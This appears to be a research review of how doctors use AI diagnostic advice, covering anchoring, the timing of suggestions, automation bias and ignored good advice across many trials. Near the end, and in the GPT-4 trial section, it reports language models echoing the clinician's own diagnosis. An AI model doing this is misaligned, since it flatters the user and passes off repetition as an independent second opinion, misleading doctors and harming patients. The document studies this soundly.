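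The best-supported explanation is that doctors dismiss good advice. In the nephrology trial, 178 of the doctors' initial answers were wrong when GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of them and left 93 wrong, although the right diagnosis was on the screen. They could have listed it alongside their own favourite, because the trial counted an answer as right if any of its three diagnoses was correct. Interviews after the AMIE study also showed that doctors tended to hold on to their first lists. McDuff and colleagues describe this as anchoring and add that having to write down a list before seeing AMIE's may have made it worse.

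Doctors also have good reason to be selective, since they can't know in advance which suggestions are right. Their caution helped in the nephrology trial, where only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But they would have done better overall by accepting every suggestion, which would have gained them 178 right answers and lost at most 69, a net gain of at least 109. By being selective, they gained 85 and lost one, a net gain of 84.

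That calculation applies to a strong model on cases with one known answer. With a weaker model, the same caution could be the better policy. The calculation also doesn't explain why doctors rejected the right answers. They may have trusted their own first idea too much, or known too little about the suggested disease to see that it fitted.

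## Seeing the suggestion before or after forming a view

Doctors in the nephrology trial kept many wrong answers even when the right one was on the screen, perhaps because they had already written down their own. They might have accepted more of GPT-5's suggestions if they had seen them first, but they might also have thought less for themselves.

In an *AI-first* workflow, the expert sees the model's answer before recording her own. In an *AI-second* workflow, she records her own answer, then sees the model's and can change hers. For the woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, an AI-first doctor reads "gastroenteritis" at the top of the model's list before forming a view. An AI-second doctor writes down "appendicitis" and then finds that the model ranked it fourth.

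Kostopoulou and colleagues give two reasons for showing suggestions early. A late suggestion has to compete with evidence the doctor collected to test her own first ideas, and she may find it hard to see the case differently once one explanation makes sense of it. An early list also has a practical advantage because it could appear automatically, whereas doctors may seldom use a program they have to consult themselves. In one trial their paper cites, junior doctors looked at Isabel's advice for only about 2% of patients.

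The reason to wait is that an early suggestion may anchor the doctor. She would then have no independent judgment to compare with the model's, and could miss an error she would have caught alone.

Both predictions can be true, because people can anchor on their own first answer as well as on a model's. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right in 60 of 100 cases and a model in 80. Both are right in 50 cases, only the model in 30, only the doctor in 10, and neither in 10. Suppose also that when only one is right, the doctor has an 80% chance of settling on the answer that came first.

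- AI-first: 50 + 24 + 2 = 76 correct
- AI-second: 50 + 6 + 8 = 64 correct

In this example, seeing the model's answer first gives a higher total only because the model is more accurate than the doctor. If their accuracy were swapped, the totals would swap too. A doctor who could always tell which answer was right would get 90 in either order. So when doctors in a trial do better by seeing the AI's answer first, the reason may be that the model was accurate rather than that the doctors reasoned better.

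### Early and late lists for family doctors

Kostopoulou and colleagues tested both timings on 297 family doctors in England, who each diagnosed nine simulated patients online. All the doctors first read the patient's age, sex, medical history and reason for the visit, such as chest pain. The control group then asked a researcher by phone for any other facts they wanted and gave a diagnosis.

The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses before requesting any information. The list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and they could reopen it later. The late group gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of conditions that their questions had not ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

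The control group was right in 63% of cases, the early group in 69% and the late group in 65%. The early list produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, while chance could easily explain the late group's small advantage. The evidence that an early list is better than a late one is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers compared each kind of list only with no list, and the confidence intervals for the early and late groups overlap.

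In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015) repeated the trial with 150 family doctors in Greece, and the result held up. Doctors given the list early had 1.67 times the control group's odds of a correct diagnosis, and those given it late rarely changed their minds. Across both trials, the early list multiplied the odds by 1.40, enough to raise accuracy from 63% to about 70%.

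The researchers generated the early lists with a diagnostic program and had two family doctors check them. Every list contained the correct diagnosis, which would not be guaranteed with a model's list. The trials therefore show what a complete list can do at the start of a consultation, but not what happens when the list omits the patient's disease.

In 2017 the same group tested early suggestions in consultations with actors playing patients. Thirty-four family doctors each saw six patients without help. On a later day, they each saw six others using a program that listed possible diagnoses as soon as the doctor entered the reason for the visit. Accuracy rose from 49.5% without the program to 58% with it, and consultations did not get significantly longer. Although the doctors always used the program second, practice probably does not explain the gain, because they did not improve over the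 course of either session. The trial did not test late suggestions, so it cannot show that they would have failed.

According to Kourtidis and colleagues, a later analysis of the doctors' notes from these consultations found that doctors without the program mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis. With it, they also recorded observations that bore on other possibilities. In the English online trial, however, doctors with a list did not ask for more information than the control group. If early lists help, they may do so by changing which questions doctors ask or how they interpret the answers, rather than how much they ask.

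### Isabel at the start or the end

A Canadian trial had a different result. Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, gave 16 written cases to 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practising doctors. Everyone first listed possible diagnoses from the patient's age, sex and main complaint (for example, a 32-year-old man with double vision and difficulty swallowing). The early group then used Isabel, revised their list, read the rest of the case and revised the list again. The late group read the rest of the case before using Isabel.

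| | Early group: length of list | Early group: right diagnosis included | Late group: length of list | Late group: right diagnosis included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 5.6 | 12% | 5.1 | 11% |
| Second list | 8.0 (after Isabel) | 19% | 5.3 (after full case) | 21% |
| Final list | 7.1 (after full case) | 25% | 6.2 (after Isabel) | 30% |

Isabel improved coverage by 7 percentage points when used early and 9 points when used late. Early use added more diagnoses, but the late group's final lists were shorter and included the right diagnosis more often, by 5 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 8). This is a direct comparison of the two timings, which the English trial lacks.

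The result seems to contradict at least one of the researchers' predictions. In the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, they predicted that Isabel would help most when people used it early. In the published article, they instead predicted that early use would lengthen the list and late use would make it more accurate.

Late users could enter any symptom in the case into Isabel, while early users could enter only the main complaint. The extra information may have improved Isabel's suggestions, which could explain the late group's better lists even if doctors were equally open to suggestions at both times. In the English trial, by contrast, the researchers made sure that the early list was complete no matter how little anyone knew about the patient.

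Another explanation, which Sibbald and colleagues suggest, is that their participants could add to a list, while the late group in the English trial had already given a single diagnosis. The Canadian trial counted a case as a success if the right diagnosis was anywhere on the list, so it does not show whether participants would have chosen that diagnosis.

The trial also had no group that looked at the cases again without Isabel, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. Students gained most, as the missing-knowledge explanation predicts. When they used Isabel late, their coverage rose from 13% to 26%, while practising doctors' coverage rose from 25% to 30%.

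### A search for the mechanism

An early list might help by making doctors less sure of their first idea. Kourtidis and colleagues expected doctors who saw a list to lose confidence, look for more facts and change their diagnosis more often. They found no consistent sign of this in their three experiments.

In the first study, 194 family doctors in England read two short cases, gave a diagnosis for each and rated their certainty. For one of the cases, they then saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses. After reading more facts, which were ambiguous, they changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Some doctors complained that the list was long, distracting and confusing.

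For the second experiment, with 248 doctors, Kourtidis and colleagues cut the list to 12 diagnoses. This time the doctors could request up to seven further facts, which the researchers had chosen to favour no diagnosis. Doctors with the list changed their diagnosis in 15% of cases and those without it in 19%, again not a significant difference. But doctors who had seen the list rated the neutral facts as more supportive of their first diagnosis, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

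The doctors' first guess was usually on the list, so they may have taken the list as confirmation. The third experiment tested this by removing the most likely diagnosis from the list. Most doctors had given that diagnosis, and the comparison below covers only those doctors.

| What the doctor saw | Changed their diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No list | 18.0% |
| List including their own diagnosis | 9.4% |
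| List without their own diagnosis | 18.9% |

Doctors who found their own guess on the list were half as likely to change it as those who did not. They also tended to search less and grow more confident, but these differences were not statistically significant, so the evidence that lists reassure doctors is suggestive at best. The doctors in the last row were a separate group recruited for the third experiment. The extra facts gave nobody a good reason to change their mind, so a doctor who kept her diagnosis was not necessarily making a mistake.

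In these experiments, doctors saw the list before most of the facts, but after naming a diagnosis and saying how sure they were. In the earlier English and Greek trials, doctors in the early group had not yet named a diagnosis when they saw the list. This difference may matter a great deal. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that stating a diagnosis so soon may have made doctors reluctant to change it. If so, an early list has to arrive before the doctor commits to a diagnosis, not just before she examines the patient.

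This is only one possible explanation. The doctors in the earlier trials set aside about three hours, could ask any question they liked and received individual feedback. Those in the three experiments typically spent about ten minutes and received a £10 voucher, and may not have given the list much attention.

### Radiologists who committed first

The trials so far used lists from older diagnostic programs. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied a system that gives a verdict. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 abnormalities were present. The AI gave each abnormality a confidence score and put a red triangle next to the names of those scoring at least 60%.

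Eleven radiologists saw this advice together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own decisions first, then saw the advice and could revise them. The researchers judged accuracy against the majority view of at least ten radiologists who had examined the same X-rays earlier.

| | AI-first | AI-second |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 91% | 89% |
| Accepted an abnormality that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
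| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only abnormalities on which radiologists usually agree.

The overall figures are close partly because most abnormalities are absent from most X-rays. Only 7% were present, so answering "absent" every time would have been right 93% of the time. The difference in accepting flagged abnormalities is more informative, although just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

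The radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they changed their answer only about 5% of the time.

The red triangles allow a sharper test of anchoring. Abnormalities with AI scores of 59% and 61% are rated almost the same, but only the second gets a triangle. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of abnormalities that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. AI-second radiologists reported 25% and 40%. They rarely revised anything, so most of their 15-point rise must come from real differences between the X-rays. The AI-first group's rise was 13 points larger, which suggests that the triangle itself influenced them.

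The two groups differed mainly on abnormalities that don't need immediate care. For these, the AI-first group accepted 76% of the AI's flags and the AI-second group accepted 65%. For abnormalities that do need immediate care, the groups accepted flags about equally often (67% and 65%). Radiologists may check more carefully when a mistake would be dangerous. Fogliato and colleagues thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

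When radiologists saw an abnormality that the AI had not flagged, those in the AI-first group also wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the AI-second group. The standard errors are large, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But the pattern suggests that people who commit to a view before seeing the AI's may dismiss a disagreement that should make them hesitate.

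Both groups spent about 190 seconds per X-ray on average, so committing first did not take longer. But the AI-second group found the advice useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, and tended to say that it slowed them down. Fogliato and colleagues think people resent having to reopen a task they have just finished.

### GPT-4 as a first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the main trial of this timing with a language model. It used the same six written cases and the same scoring as the first GPT-4 trial, which had found little benefit from giving physicians the ordinary chatbot. This time the researchers wrote detailed instructions that made GPT-4 follow a set procedure.

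Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through as many cases as they could in an hour. The 27 in the AI-first group pasted in the case and saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their answers. The 43 in the AI-second group first wrote complete answers using resources such as Google and UpToDate, then pasted in the case and their answers and decided whether to keep or revise them.

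GPT-4 also produced a table that compared its diagnoses with the physician's, marked where they agreed and criticised each one. The AI-second group saw this table straight away, and the AI-first group could ask for it. Physicians in both groups could then discuss the case with the model.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

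As in the first trial, these are marks on a scoring guide, not the percentage of patients whom physicians diagnosed correctly.

Physicians in both workflows scored clearly higher than the 75% baseline without AI. The trial had no separate group that worked without AI throughout, so this baseline came from the AI-second group's first answers. Physicians who know that help is coming may not try as hard, but there is little sign of that here, since the control group in the earlier trial scored 74% on the same cases. Some of the AI-second group's improvement could still come from looking at each case twice.

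The 3-point difference between AI-first and AI-second was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of AI-second to about 8 points in favour of AI-first. AI-first could therefore still have a worthwhile advantage, but a large advantage for AI-second is unlikely.

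AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient. They did no better at listing findings for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point difference came from one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers used a simple test that didn't account for each physician contributing several cases. The result is tentative, but it justifies a larger trial.

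Only the AI-second group has a record of what each physician thought before seeing the advice. After they saw it, scores on a four-point scale for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The rises were also bigger. More than half were of two points or more, while all but one of the falls were of a single point. The rises added up to 102 points and the falls to 13. Perfect scores went from 61 to 88.

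Nobody can make the same count for the AI-first group, because those physicians didn't write down their own answers before seeing GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have led some of them to give wrong answers where they would have been right alone.

The high quality of the advice also makes the trial a limited test of anchoring. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so a physician who simply copied it would have scored about the same. The AI-first group's score of 85% is consistent with physicians weighing good advice carefully, but also with physicians mostly accepting it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires cases where the model is wrong.

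AI-second may also have done slightly worse because the model saw the physician's answers before giving its own and tended to repeat them. This made the second opinion less independent than the researchers had intended. An AI-second workflow might do better if the model couldn't see the physician's answers.

### What could reconcile the results

In these trials, an "early" suggestion can come before the expert has given an answer, before she has the facts, or both.

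| | Had the expert already answered? | Facts available | Form of the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors, early list | No | Few | About 17 diagnoses in random order | More accurate than with no list |
| Family doctors, late list | Yes, one diagnosis | Those the doctor had requested | Diagnoses not yet ruled out | No clear benefit |
| Certainty experiments | Yes, one diagnosis | Few | 12 to 23 diagnoses | No clear effect |
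| Isabel, early | Yes, a list | Few | List based on the main complaint | Coverage up 7 points |
| Isabel, late | Yes, a list | All | List based on the whole case | Coverage up 9 points |
| Radiologists, AI-first | No | All | Yes-or-no verdicts | Agreed more with the AI, right or wrong |
| Radiologists, AI-second | Yes, verdicts | All | Yes-or-no verdicts | Almost never revised |
| GPT-4, AI-first | No | All | Five ranked diagnoses and next steps | Scored 85% |
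| GPT-4, AI-second | Yes, full answers | All | The same, with a critique | Scored 82% |

The kind of answer an expert has already given seems to matter more than whether she has written anything down. People who had given a single diagnosis or verdict mostly kept it, while people who had written a list readily added to it. Doctors who form a view before seeing the AI's suggestions might therefore use more of its advice if they were first asked for several possibilities instead of one answer. None of these trials directly compared asking for one answer with asking for several.

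Late advice can also help after a doctor has given a firm answer. Physicians in Everett's AI-second group improved on their first answers, and doctors in the nephrology trial corrected nearly half of the errors that GPT-5 could have fixed. Both groups had advice from a strong language model, whereas the family doctors' late advice was only a list of conditions they had not ruled out, with no preferred diagnosis or reasons for one.

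An endocrinology study found the reverse of the radiologists' pattern. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases alone, then reconsidered them with the output of PULSE, an AI system that searches the medical literature. Another three junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start. The doctors who first diagnosed the cases alone ended up agreeing with PULSE more than the others did (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 for the leading diagnosis, against 0.29 to 0.75), although the two groups were about equally accurate.

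The groups were small and made up of different doctors, so personal habits could explain this. But PULSE was also far more accurate than the doctors it advised. Its leading diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone. The veterinary radiologists were experts in a task on which experts often disagree, and they had more reason to trust their first impression.

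The length and form of the advice affect how easily someone can anchor on it. A list of 17 diagnoses in random order does not favour any of them, so a doctor still has to decide what to investigate, whereas a red triangle gives her the answer. A chatbot's reply usually falls between the two, with several diagnoses in order of likelihood and an argument for the first. The success of giving family doctors unranked lists early is therefore weak support for showing a doctor a model's top diagnosis before she has examined the patient.

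The radiology study and the GPT-4 trial could not show whether seeing the AI's advice first changes which facts doctors collect, because all the facts were available before the AI gave its opinion. In a clinic, early advice could prompt a doctor to order a test she would have forgotten, or lead her to skip one. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their written cases left out this step of diagnosis.

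Time pressure may also strengthen the influence of advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, found that people's judgments shifted towards the AI's estimate, and the results suggest they shifted more when people had to hurry. A workflow that seems safe in an unhurried experiment may cause more anchoring in a busy emergency department.

The radiology figures give a rough idea of how good an adviser must be before AI-first is worth its risks. On abnormalities where radiologists usually agree, seeing the advice first raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the gain and the loss balance when

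**2a = 4(1 − a)**

which gives *a* = 2/3. AI-first would do better with an adviser that is right more than two-thirds of the time, and AI-second with a worse one. The standard errors are about as large as the differences, so the true threshold could be well above or below this, and it will differ between tasks.

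## What happens when the suggestion is wrong

In most of the trials with language models, the model did better than the doctors, so a doctor could have scored well by copying it. To study bad advice, researchers either look at cases an AI got wrong or plant errors in its advice.

### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) planted errors in advice from ChatGPT-4o. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional resources and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians, chosen at random, could read the original recommendations, while the other half could read a set in which three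 of the six contained errors.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a scoring guide much like the one in the first GPT-4 trial, which gave points for reasoning and next steps as well as the final diagnosis.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
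| Accuracy of the final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors did harm only in the cases where they appeared, physicians lost about 28 points on those cases and about 37 points on the final diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger.

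The course did not make physicians immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a nudge would protect physicians better.

The comparison group had good advice, so the gap shows how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good. It doesn't show that the flawed recommendations made them do worse than they would have done alone, because nobody in the trial worked without AI. In the same research group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with similar training scored about 43% without a model. If physicians in the later trial would also have scored 43% alone, advice that was wrong half the time still raised their scores by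 about 30 points, but if they would have scored 80%, it lowered them. We can't assume the earlier figure applies, because the two trials tested different physicians.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

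### Making the same mistake as the AI

Some researchers count any match with an AI's mistake as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, used this definition. But a doctor might have made the same mistake without the AI.

In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the researchers compared each one with the diagnosis made without it. The AI was wrong in 120 of these cases, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of them. Counting all 93 as over-reliance would probably overstate the problem, because the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of them. In the other 12, the pathologist went from a right diagnosis to the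 AI's wrong one.

The figures imply that pathologists had been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so the 12 right answers they lost to the AI's mistakes were at least 31% of the right answers they had. Over the whole trial, the AI still helped far more often than it hurt. Pathologists corrected 477 wrong diagnoses with its help, while 32 diagnoses got worse.

### Errors corrected and right answers lost

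The endocrinology study of PULSE also compared doctors' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's output. Huang and colleagues report that the five junior specialists who first worked alone then corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of the cases they had got wrong. PULSE was also wrong in some of those cases, so the specialists accepted its good advice at higher rates than these.

Huang and colleagues describe switches from a right diagnosis to a wrong one as rare, but this seems inconsistent with their other figures. On their own, the five specialists were right in 34.6% of cases. If they had corrected 35.4% of their errors and kept every right answer, their average would have risen to about 58%, yet none finished above 56.1%. If they had corrected 41% of their errors and finished with 52% accuracy, both in the middle of the reported ranges, they would have lost about a quarter of their right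 answers.

PULSE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. After seeing its output, each of the five specialists got at most 3 of those 35 right. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's output from the start, and each got 3 to 14 of them right. Because the two groups were different doctors, we can't attribute the difference to when they saw the output.

The residents seem to have gained the most. The three who used PULSE from the start were right in 48.8% to 62.2% of cases, compared with 23.4% for residents working without it. A resident who had copied PULSE every time would have scored 57%. These results show that good AI advice can bring inexperienced doctors up to roughly the AI's own level, but they don't show that the residents could tell good advice from bad.

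### Does experience protect?

If a lack of knowledge makes doctors susceptible to misleading clues, experienced doctors should be better at rejecting bad advice. Studies of medical images partly support this idea.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises one of them, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but even they got most of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. As in the trial in Pakistan, these figures compare bad advice with good advice.

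In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists in Munich read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and once without it. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless. The table shows how often the radiologists rated those harmless spots as certainly not an aneurysm.

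| Readers (three in each group) | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology | 63% | 23% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 60% | 47% |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 63% | 63% |

Only the residents' change was statistically significant. Residents also recommended a follow-up MRI in 21 of their 30 ratings of these spots, up from 9 without AI. Half of the false alarms were loops in ordinary blood vessels, and a specialist who has seen many such loops has a specific reason to dismiss the AI's mark. This fits the view that knowledge protects doctors from wrong suggestions, but each group had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn or trusting person could change the result.

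The same residents benefited most when the AI was right. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while both groups of certified readers found at least 94% alone. Banning inexperienced readers from using the AI would therefore prevent false alarms, but those readers would miss more aneurysms.

Experts can defer to an AI without being persuaded by it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up on an AI's finding even if they doubted it, and knowing more about aneurysms would not remove those legal concerns.

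Evidence from ordinary practice gives less reason to think experience helps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 389 radiologists at a large academic health system as it introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The study found no clear relationship between radiologists' experience and how often they agreed with the AI. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, and others accepted nearly all of them.

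On average, the radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. We can't tell which from these rates alone, because they don't measure how often the radiologists would have been right when the AI was wrong.

### Adding up gains and losses

An AI's advice can improve an expert's answer only when the expert is wrong and the AI is right. It can do damage when the expert is right and the AI is wrong. The net effect on accuracy is

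**gain = P(expert wrong, AI right) × rate of good switches − P(expert right, AI wrong) × rate of bad switches**

The rate of good switches is how often the expert adopts the AI's answer when she was initially wrong and the AI is right. The rate of bad switches is how often she gives up her own answer when she was initially right and the AI is wrong.

If an expert is right about 70 of 100 patients, an AI is right about 80, and their errors are independent, the expert is wrong and the AI right for 0.3 × 80 = 24 patients. If she switches to the AI's answer in 45% of those cases, she corrects 10.8 errors. She is right and the AI wrong for 0.7 × 20 = 14 patients, and if she switches in 15% of those cases, she loses 2.1 right answers. Her accuracy rises by about 9 percentage points. The table gives the results for better and worse advisers at the same switch rates.

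| AI is right | Errors corrected per 100 patients | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.2 | 1.1 | +11.1 |
| 80% | 10.8 | 2.1 | +8.7 |
| 60% | 8.1 | 4.2 | +3.9 |
| 44% | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 30% | 4.1 | 7.4 | −3.3 |

This expert diagnoses correctly 70% of the time. An AI that is right only 44% of the time doesn't lower her accuracy on average, because she is three times as likely to accept its advice when it is right as when it is wrong. If she were equally likely to accept right and wrong advice, the AI would have to be right 70% of the time to avoid lowering her accuracy.

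The assumption that the expert and the AI err independently is too simple. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) notes that the cases an AI gets wrong may be harder for people too. If so, wrong suggestions can change fewer of the expert's right answers, but the AI also corrects fewer of her errors.

All the numbers in the formula can be found in an experiment with 46 physicians working in dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had each physician answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA, along with the passages it cited, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's answer was right, but not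 both.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right (171 decisions) | 110 | 61 |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong (48 decisions) | 31 | 17 |

The rate of good switches was 64% and the rate of bad switches was 35%, both higher than in the invented example. The formula gives a gain of 93 right answers, or 12.6 percentage points. The actual gain was 11.8 points, because physicians also abandoned six right answers that CORA had agreed with.

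CORA was wrong on 20% of the questions the physicians had got wrong, but on only 9% of those they had got right. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the corrections may have come from taking a second look.

Physicians were most likely to give up a right answer when they believed a cited passage supported CORA's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control how convincing the passages were.

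### Reasonable deference and automation bias

A doctor who follows a reliable adviser will sometimes give up a right answer, even when following it is her best choice. Suppose that 100 patients each have either appendicitis or gastroenteritis. The doctor diagnoses 70 of them correctly and the model 80, with independent errors. They disagree on 38 patients, and the model is right on 24 of those. If the doctor has no way to know which 24, she should follow the model every time they disagree. She will then lose 14 right answers, gain 24 and diagnose 80 patients correctly.

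With the switch rates from the earlier example, she would lose only about two right answers, but her final accuracy would be slightly lower, at 78.7%. A researcher who looked only at the cases the model got wrong would conclude that the first doctor showed automation bias and the second hardly did, even though the first diagnosed more patients correctly.

Whether switching to the model's diagnosis counts as automation bias depends on what the doctor could have found out. If the patient's abdomen shows clear signs of appendicitis and the doctor switches to "gastroenteritis" because the model suggested it, she has ignored evidence that should have led her to reject the suggestion. The same switch may be reasonable if the signs are ambiguous and the model has a good record.

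Experiments with planted errors make it hard to judge whether experts trust AI too much. A physician who knows from experience that ChatGPT is usually right may reasonably trust it, and will then do badly in a trial where it is wrong half the time. Norman objected that researchers studying misleading clues had chosen cases in which a normally useful clue was misleading, and the same objection applies here. In the mammogram study, ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists some reason to trust the eleventh.

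Adding a group without AI would show whether bad advice is worse than none, but not whether doctors defer too much, because even doctors who defer the right amount will sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one. To measure that, researchers need to record each doctor's answer before showing the advice, and the AI has to make mistakes about as often as it would in practice. If doctors' original answers were right more often than the AI's in the cases where they switched to its answer, they deferred too much. They deferred too little if the AI was right more often than they were in the cases where they kept their own answer.

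By this test, the physicians in the CORA experiment deferred too little. Their switches turned out well in 110 cases and badly in 17. When they didn't switch, CORA was right in 61 cases and they were right in 31. Accepting all of CORA's answers would have raised their accuracy by about five points, to 87.5%. Even in disagreements where a cited passage seemed to support CORA, deferring was the better choice on average, since CORA was right in 121 and the physician in 23.

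Doctors can defer to a model the right amount on average and still defer too much in particular kinds of cases. They might be right to trust it on common rashes and wrong to trust it on rare ones, so researchers should apply the test separately to groups of cases that a doctor could recognise in advance. Researchers could also give different doctors advisers of different known accuracy. If doctors with a poor adviser accept its answers as readily as doctors with a good one, they aren't taking its reliability into account.

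The test has two other weaknesses. Asking doctors to write down an answer first may make them more reluctant to change it, so the test could understate how much they defer to the AI in ordinary use. It also counts all errors equally, but a doctor may be right to resist advice to send a patient home, even if that advice is usually correct, because missing an appendicitis is so dangerous.

### Ignoring good advice

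Ignoring good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people use advice from an AI whose workings they don't know, reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues say this happened because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which researchers call automation neglect, and overlooked that the AI's evidence overlapped with their own.

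The second mistake amounts to counting the same evidence twice. A radiologist who makes both mistakes could give the AI too little weight when it disagrees with her and become too confident when it agrees.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reports a small benefit from AI among 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy was 90.1% without it and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI tended to gain less from it, as the formula predicts, because they had fewer errors to correct.

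Each of the six doctors who used PULSE from the start was also wrong in between 6 and 20 of the 82 cases where its leading diagnosis was right. In the nephrology trial, too, doctors ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. The balance was very different in the Pakistan trial, where bad advice was common because the researchers had deliberately included it.

The medical information service epocrates describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that fits this pattern. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, quoted in Medical Economics, similarly argues that where AI is consistently superior, AI alone does better than people and AI together. The doctor who finished at 78.7% shows how this can happen. She improved on her own 70% but fell short of the model's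 80% because she rejected more good advice than bad.

To do better than the model, a doctor has to recognise its mistakes, and her sense of how much it helped may be unreliable. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Compared with students whose accuracy stayed the same, both groups rated the chatbot as more influential, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better.

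## When the model follows the clinician

A doctor can influence an AI model's answer as well as be influenced by it. Suppose the doctor who suspects gastroenteritis types out the young woman's symptoms and adds, "I think this is gastroenteritis. What do you think?" If the model lists gastroenteritis first, the doctor may believe she has a second opinion, even though the model has only repeated hers.

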